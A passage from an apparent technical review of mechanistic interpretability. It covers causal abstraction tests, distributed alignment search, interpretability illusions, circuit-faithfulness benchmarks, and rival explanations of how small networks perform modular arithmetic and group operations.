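A spare unit would pass this part of the test, since swapping its value never changes the output, but it would fail the random swaps. A rule that places the whole computation in P's spare units implies that h1 and h2 are irrelevant, so scrubbing fills them with values from random inputs. P is then right only half the time.

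But a rule can also pass by claiming very little. If a rule says that every component may depend on every detail of the input, the only permitted replacements come from identical inputs, so performance doesn't change. Interpreting a scrubbing score therefore requires knowing how much the rule excludes.

### Searching for variables spread over many units

Matching each variable in a rule to a single unit often fails in trained networks because variables share units. If a network stores two quantities, u and v, in two units with activations u + v and u − v, swapping either unit's activation changes both quantities. But the activations sum to 2u, so one can swap u alone by changing them only along the direction in which both increase equally.

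Distributed alignment search learns such directions. It rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, leaving the network's weights fixed, to bring the network's answers after a swap closer to the rule's.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item's cost fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four rules that each solve the task perfectly. All four therefore match Alpaca's answers equally often, so fidelity could not distinguish them.

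| Intermediate variables in the rule | Best interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower bound? | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds, as a single item | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The result favours the two boundary rules, which are compatible because the first only leaves out one of the checks. Wu and colleagues also found that the alignment held up when they changed the inputs and the instructions. The random rotation is a weak baseline. The learned rotation had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and comparing it with an untrained one doesn't show how good a match that many could produce on a network that lacks the variable. The rival rules are a better control, because the search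 could adjust just as many numbers for them and still found a poorer match.

A perfect score can also hide finer structure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two items are equal and the other whether one word entails another. The representation of entailment split into parts that recorded which words were present, but the representation of equality did not split like this.

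### Patches that open an unused pathway

Because the search optimises the effect of a swap, it may find a direction that works for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the illusion as needing two directions in a network's hidden state. One varies between the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the other affects the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between the inputs.

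A small example shows how a variable that doesn't affect the output can combine with one that never changes. Let d be −1 or +1 depending on the input, with no outgoing weight, and let s be 0 on every input, although the network would answer yes if s were 1. In the base run (d, s) is (−1, 0), and in the source run it is (1, 0). Copying the whole state from the source run into the base run doesn't change the output. But copying only the component along the direction halfway between d and s gives (0, 1), and the network answers yes because s is now 1, a value it had in neither run.

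Makelov and colleagues concluded that such patches are unfaithful because they exploit directions that the rest of the network ignores. A published reply by Wu and colleagues disputed this (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers). It argued that a real variable need not lie at right angles to the ignored directions, so a legitimate patch may pass partly through them. Suppose s normally varies together with d, so the base is (−1, −1) and the source is (1, 1). Patching along the same halfway direction now gives (1, 1), which is not suspicious because it is the source's own state.

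The reply seems right that a patch is not spurious merely because it involves an ignored direction. In this example, we need to know whether s varies in normal use, which we can learn from recorded activations but not from the interchange score. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) addresses the wider problem that interventions can put a network into states that don't otherwise occur. According to Sutter and colleagues, the paper classifies this divergence as harmless if it stays within directions the network ignores and as pernicious if it activates unnatural states that affect the computation.

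### Any rule, any network

Rotations are only one kind of map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear, and there is evidence that networks sometimes store information in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if one allows any reversible map, every rule for a task matches every network, provided that five assumptions hold:

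- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has room for the rule's variables in the order in which the rule computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for untrained transformers if one ignores rounding. When it holds, each hidden state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute the value of any variable in the rule from the hidden state. After the swap, the map can supply a hidden state that makes the network give the answer the rule predicts. The network can therefore pass the test because of computation done by the map.

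P avoids this only because it breaks the second assumption. Suppose the input (1, 1) sets both of P's hidden units to 0.01 instead of 0. P's answers stay the same, because the output unit receives only 0.02, far below the 0.5 needed to switch it on. A map can then relabel the four hidden states as follows.

| Input | Hidden state of the leaky P | Label for "x1 and x2" | Label for everything else |
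|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | false | a |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | false | b |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | false | c |
| 1, 1 | (0.01, 0.01) | true | b |

For the earlier example of base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), the swap turns "true, b" into "false, b". The map translates this back into the hidden state for (0, 1), and P outputs 1, as the rule predicts. No input produces the combinations "true, a" and "true, c", so the map can send them to any unused hidden states for which P outputs 0. Q's formula now agrees with P on all 16 pairs. No linear map could do this, because (0.01, 0.01) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three states, so no straight line separates it from them. As with Kolen's spinning wheel, the structure comes from how the observer divides up the states.

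Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, using a rule with one intermediate variable that records whether the last clause begins with the first name or the second. With a nonlinear map, the rule reached 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size while their weights were still random. These untrained models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes they can. Even after training, only the larger models could do it.

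Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then physical systems implement far too many computations. A common response was to require that the mapping also preserve causal and counterfactual relations. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough on its own, at least if the mapping is unrestricted.

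### Ruling out spurious matches

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. For the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress at the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks, however, can store variables nonlinearly. When they memorise a sequence, they can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

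In *Parasite Features*, from November 2026, Sutter and colleagues weakened this remedy by proving that even an invertible linear map can produce a false match. This requires one direction that separates the inputs by some feature, another that steers the output, and a wide enough gap between the two groups of inputs. The two directions can be unrelated in the network. The steering direction need not be dormant, so the result covers more cases than Makelov and colleagues' illusion. Under stricter assumptions, the proof extends to rotations.

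They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. They searched for the rule in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a map that consists of a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. Swapping the resulting "variable" strongly shifted the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, because the map had connected a direction that reflects gender to one that controls grammatical number.

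Sutter and colleagues also tested a more plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A rule with a carry variable predicts that swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 changes the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The slightly more flexible map found one that passed the test, but removing both of its dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss. But the same carry information could also be made to add or subtract numbers other than 10, which suggests that the link between the carry and the 10 came from the map rather than the model.

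They also checked the geometry by moving the hidden state to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording how the output changed. For both false variables, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up, and inputs already lay in the region for their own output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence that a network implements any suitable rule in a minimal sense, because the map does give control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation is explanatory. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of faces show the same relation by comparing the faces within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should be able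 to do the same with arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of its task.

The evidence partly supports this reply. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked well on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models, but interchange accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in training. A random split into training and test examples is therefore too easy a test, and the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that should not matter under the rule. Even so, testing generalisation may not reveal a parasite feature. The false variables in *Parasite Features* passed tests on held-out examples. The map only has to join two directions that already exist in the network, so it could keep working wherever they do.

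One could also penalise complicated maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. The complexity needed for a match therefore reflects training even when the best attainable score doesn't. However, it is hard to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier, and Sutter and colleagues note that it was never settled. A comparison with an untrained network, like Abdullah X's, is easier to defend than an absolute score if the maps are the same size.

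*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks have the same interpretation without naming a rule. It changes parts of the first network that don't affect its behaviour, which produces variants with the same interpretation, and then measures whether the second network's activations resemble the first's as closely as the variants' do. A score near 1 means that they do. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models but only 0.13 across the two families, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method compares activations through linear maps, so it still depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

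### Rules that match part of the time

Most real matches are incomplete, and an accuracy of 70% might mean that the rule is wrong or that the network follows it only on some inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this problem in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested seven rules at each layer. Three store one of the numbers (x, y or z), three store the sum of two, and one stores the sum of all three.

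Up to layer 4, the rules that store a single number matched well, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the complete sum matched. Between these layers, no rule that stores part of the sum matched fully. The rule that stores x + y matched better than the rules for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and cannot use z while it processes y. The complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, but this shows only that the answer depends on the inputs through some set of activations.

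Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine rules. A combined rule uses x + y as its intermediate variable for some inputs and a different variable for others, and makes no claim about intermediate steps for the rest. They report its interchange accuracy and its strength, which is the number of inputs for which it does make such a claim. Raising one tends to lower the other. On this task and one in Boolean logic, combined rules covered more inputs than single rules at every level of accuracy. Because the method learns which inputs to assign to each rule, it could choose a division that only fits the results it was learned from, so the division must also work on new inputs before one can treat it as part of the mechanism.

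## Trials on networks whose mechanism is known

If a rule scores badly on GPT-2, either the rule or the test may be at fault, and nobody has an independent account of GPT-2's mechanism to settle which. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a mechanism, which means choosing the intermediate steps and building or training a network to follow them. They can then test an extraction method against steps they already know. The MONKS trials fixed only the rule behind the labels, not the steps the network used to compute them.

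### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

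Their main example computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

1. Mark each position 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr converts the program into a graph and lists the values each operation can produce. It turns each operation into an MLP or attention block and places the blocks in layers, so that each runs after the ones it depends on. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and outputs the weights. In the example, one MLP layer computes the marks, one attention head computes the averages, and each of the 14 dimensions has a known meaning.

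Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled ones more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. They applied this to a program that sorts numbers by finding each number's target position and moving it there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original network has a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. Training had changed how the network represents a step, so the program no longer described the mechanism exactly.

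Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to read compiled weights and write out the program, using about 533,000 generated examples. On new networks, 26% of its programs were identical to the originals, and 73% gave the same answers. Some differences are trivial. In one case, the model wrote "absolute value" where the original replaced negative numbers with zero, which made no difference because the variable was never negative. But a fidelity score would treat every program in the 73% as perfect, including any that takes different steps. In a sample of the generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 inputs, though only about 5% were exact duplicates.

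### Networks trained to carry a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built transformers with known mechanisms. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, then trained the transformer to give the same answers as the program after matching interchange interventions on both.

Training a network so that swapping a circuit component has the predicted effect isn't enough to determine its mechanism. Suppose one component should compute 3x + 2, and two others outside the circuit each compute x, with one added to the output and the other subtracted. The two normally cancel, but swapping either one changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped components outside the circuit during training and penalised any change in the answer.

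InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, including one with a simplified indirect-object circuit. In the 16 that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, swapping a component outside the planted circuit changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and usually never. The circuit that people found by hand in GPT-2 small has a less clear boundary. Swapping a component inside it changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside.

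A planted circuit can do badly under a different ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Zero-ablating components outside the circuit in one network changed its answers a median of 75% of the time. Training had stopped these components from passing on information that varies between inputs, but they could still supply a constant that the circuit needs. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

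The networks resemble ordinary ones more than Tracr's do. On one task, the KL divergence between their weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for Tracr's. When ACDC pruned the networks at different thresholds, their accuracy correlated with that of ordinary networks at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's. But each network is small and runs one algorithm, so it has little need to reuse components for different purposes, which language models do.

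Gupta and colleagues then measured how well five search methods recovered the planted circuits. A method's score on a task is the chance that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. They compared ACDC with each other method by calculating how often a random ACDC score was higher than a random score from the other method, counting ties as half. ACDC scored higher than EAP 91% of the time but higher than EAP-IG only 55% of the time, which was not a significant difference. It scored higher 74% of the time against subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, and 54% of the time against a version of subnetwork probing that selects edges.

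EAP did much worse than ACDC on these networks, whereas Syed and colleagues found the opposite on circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP's poor result may come from the way Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits. EAP relies on gradients, which they found to be very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

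A search method needs a score that distinguishes better circuits from worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness as such a score on 14 tasks. Ten use InterpBench networks. The other four use circuits that people found in pretrained language models: the indirect-object task, Greater-Than (completing a date range with a later year), completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms.

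They first created rival circuits without any search method. Starting from the known or published circuit, they removed some of its components or edges at random and added the same number from outside, so the size never changed. The edits ranged from a single replacement to 75% of the circuit. They gave each circuit two scores, using 100 prompts for the first and 100 different prompts for the second:

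- Faithfulness is the average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
- Held-out agreement is the share of answers on which the circuit matches the model, mistakes included, when resampling replaces everything outside the circuit. For Greater-Than, it is instead the share of completions that give a later year.

Faithfulness *misranks* a pair of circuits, B and W, when

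agreement(B) > agreement(W), but faithfulness(W) > faithfulness(B)

Geng and colleagues varied the ablation used to compute the faithfulness score but always measured agreement with resampling. For comparison, ranking circuits at random would put about half of all pairs in the wrong order, if there were no ties.

With resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the wrong order on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. On Greater-Than, switching to zero ablation raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is close to chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had 25.5 percentage points less agreement on average.

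In one InterpBench network, which swaps neighbouring numbers in a list, zero ablation led to the wrong choice in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited one. The average loss was 61 points. The planted circuit has 99.89% agreement, so losses this large can occur only when the edited circuit scores higher on faithfulness. With resampling, the rate of wrong choices was 1.1%.

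Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked on the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Resampling | Average loss of agreement with resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
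| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The resampling rates of 13.2% to 24.4% make the problem sound more serious than the losses do. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss is three answers out of 300. Some misrankings may be due only to the choice of prompts.

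Other misrankings may occur because the two scores measure different things. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 55% and another 45%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of 0.007 but gives the wrong answer. A circuit that gives them 95% and 5% gives the right answer but has a divergence of 0.69. Preferring the first circuit counts as misranking, although its probabilities are much closer to the model's.

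These explanations are less convincing for the larger losses. Among edited circuits on the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings with resampling led to losses of at least five points, as did 10,607 of the 16,234 with zero ablation. Using other measures did not solve the problem. Among the circuits found by search on these tasks, with resampling, scores based on logits misranked 16.4% of pairs and scores based on probabilities misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

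### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to *context distortion*, in which ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Suppose a component switches on when its inputs total more than 10, and it normally receives 8 from inside the circuit and 3 from outside. Zero ablation removes the 3 from outside, so the component switches off even though it belongs in the circuit. A circuit that omits the component may then score just as well.

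To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs in which the better circuit led by at least half a point but faithfulness ranked it lower on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the intact model's values on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections to find one that made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher, then checked it on the held-out prompts. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, a selection at the smallest level they tried was enough, typically the outside connections into a single component.

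The result shows that signals from outside a circuit can determine which circuit looks more faithful. It held for 49 of the 50 pairs misranked with resampling, so using activations from real prompts doesn't prevent the problem. But the search had 50 attempts per pair, so the figure of 96 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information the circuit would not compute on its own.

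Held-out agreement tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers, which is one requirement of recovery, but Geng and colleagues state that a circuit could do this without being the mechanism. Agreement depends on resampling, so context distortion can affect it too. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, which could mean that the circuit is incomplete or that resampling disrupts it.

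On average, agreement fell as the edits moved further from the original circuit. For the indirect-object task, it fell from 99% after one replacement to 48% after three quarters of the circuit had been replaced. But on all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. We cannot tell from agreement whether these circuits contain every important planted connection.

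Counting shared connections would be more direct, though the result can depend on how they are counted. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a transformer trained on short logical proofs. The circuits seemed to share most of their top attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when the ties were broken at random.

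### Recovering the program

A method can find the right components without showing what they compute. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to recover whole programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. They rewrote each transformer as a long program, used interventions to find parts they could delete, and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations where possible. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this process reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count the characters and output the most common one.

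When the network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, the method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed on all six tasks and languages where the network couldn't handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues think those networks probably don't contain a short program. But a failure can also come from the method itself. It failed on a network for brackets nested up to three deep, though it had succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, because one of its simplifying steps didn't work there.

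Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, which this report calls fidelity. Their program is more likely than a TREPAN tree to describe the mechanism, because its parts come from the network's weights, but they had no planted program to compare it with.

*Pando* (2026) fine-tunes language models to give the answers a decision tree would give. It then tests whether tools for looking inside a model help someone predict its answers after seeing only ten examples. Fine-tuning determines the model's answers but not the steps it takes to reach them, so this is a test of whether the tools help with prediction, not of whether they recover the mechanism.

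Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language-model agents could explain the steps in 84 InterpBench networks. They told the agents which components formed each circuit and asked what each of the 163 components did. The agents proposed an explanation, wrote code to test it with interventions, and tried again if it failed. The best agent chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best average score for descriptions of individual components was 0.59 out of 1, although the best agent described the overall task correctly for 83% of networks.

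An agent can describe the task correctly without learning anything about the mechanism. On 31 of the networks, a general coding agent described the task correctly as often as the more structured agent, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

Another way to test a description is to build a new network from it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), 200-word descriptions were enough to rebuild networks for 13 algorithmic tasks, and the rebuilt networks had perfect accuracy on hidden test cases. They had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks rebuilt without a description. The descriptions evidently conveyed something about how to do the tasks with fewer parameters,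 but the new networks could be similar in size and give the same answers without taking the same steps as the originals. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) suggests that networks written this way, with a description of every unit, could become test cases for interpretability methods if their weights were more like those of trained networks.

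## Competing explanations of how networks do arithmetic

A network trained in the usual way has no planted mechanism, so researchers can test an explanation of it only against the network itself and against rival explanations. Arithmetic suits this kind of test because small networks can learn it perfectly, researchers can run them on every possible input, and several groups have explained similar networks in different ways.

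### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the transformer eventually got nearly all the others right too.

On their account, the network adds by rotating, as the hand of a clock does. It first places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. It then combines the two inputs:

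cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

One can check 8 + 6 by hand on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. 8 is at 240° (cosine −0.5, sine −0.87) and 6 is at 180° (cosine −1, sine 0). The first two identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

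With 113 numbers on a circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one at a single frequency. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one would total only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, that account for nearly all of the map from hidden units to logits. For each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in activity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, the error that training minimises, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Accuracy did not change when they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units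 with formulas that each use one frequency.

The fall in loss means that the description, like MofN's rules, omits something that slightly harmed the network. The omission matters little here, because the loss was already below one millionth.

The ablations also showed that the network's mechanism changed during training while its answers on the training pairs stayed the same. Early in training, the network memorised these pairs and got them all right. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on them, although its loss without the ablation stayed flat. The network was replacing memorisation with trigonometry, but a fidelity score on the training pairs would not have changed.

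### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, whose heads could not adjust where they attended. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers on circles, but only the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock.

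The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, but constant attention leaves the network with little more than addition and ReLU units. The alternative, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza, uses those to find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and double the midpoint's angle. ReLU units can approximate this doubling because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

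| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of midpoint | Midpoint's distance from centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 | 60°, or 2 o'clock |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 | 420°, or 2 o'clock |
| 1 + 7 | 30°, 210° | none | 0 | none |

The midpoints for 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 lie on opposite sides of the centre, and doubling brings them to the same answer. The pizza method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then always the centre of the circle, even for sums with different answers, such as 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

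The two algorithms give an answer c these scores on one circle:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1, while the pizza gives it a score that depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a ratio called distance irrelevance. It is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the logit's spread over all pairs. The ratio was 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for the one with constant attention. Pizza networks typically have values below 0.4.

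The results of an intervention were consistent with the measurement. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the numbers' positions to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's logits. The clock formula explained 75% of the same variation, so someone who had never thought of the pizza formula could easily have concluded that the clock formula roughly described the network.

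Distance irrelevance is calculated only from a network's outputs, but it can distinguish networks that give identical answers because it depends on how strongly each network favours the right one. Removing frequencies would probably damage both networks, since both depend on circles. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports such a test on models that learned modular addition and subtraction in two artificial languages. Five frequency components were necessary and sufficient to preserve each model's solution. The paper notes that this does not establish that the two languages use the same frequencies or identical circuits.

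Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Researchers have since re-examined how fundamental the difference between clock and pizza is. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares the overall shapes of the networks' representations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits a 2025 paper with unifying all the known addition algorithms under an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. (The exact theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5.) Algorithms that share a framework can still differ in their steps, so this unification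 would not invalidate the measured difference in logits.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* extends the analysis to modular multiplication, where an earlier study had found that networks use all frequencies, with no simple pattern. Replacing each number with an exponent turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. A pattern may therefore look complicated only because the numbers are not ordered by their exponents.

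### Combining shuffles

Addition is one example of a group, a set of things that one can combine and undo according to certain rules. The 120 shuffles of five cards are another, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles, a and b, and name the single shuffle ab that has the same effect as doing both.

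They explained the networks with representation theory, which assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. For every possible answer c, it then multiplies this result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the trace, is largest when c is ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

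In the main network, the traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the hidden-layer directions that carry the more important matrix for ab raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant activations with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture and reached a different conclusion. A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

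In one example, a neuron tests whether ab belongs to this coset, meaning that it moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose that b comes first and moves that card to place i, and that a then moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The card ends up in place 1 exactly when i equals j. The neuron gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracts the value of i from the value of j. If the result isn't zero, the card has not reached place 1. A ReLU turns negative results into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the tests for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places identify any shuffle.

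Much of the evidence fits both accounts because both can produce the same scores. For the more important representation, the trace equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. It is 4 when c is the correct answer and 2 when c has two cards swapped. A network could reach those scores by multiplying matrices or by counting shared cosets, so the match between traces and logits does not favour either account.

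The activations of individual neurons provided better evidence. Across 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, Stander and colleagues found that the activity of over 99% of neurons depended at least partly on cosets, and usually almost entirely. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons for different cosets of the same kind, which often belong to the same representation, the correlation was about zero. This suggests that the networks compute with individual cosets, not whole representations. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except with the simplest representation, which records only whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps.

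They also ran interventions to test the coset account, and every result matched their predictions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use in this way, so the coset account must be false for these networks.

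| Intervention | Accuracy, shuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
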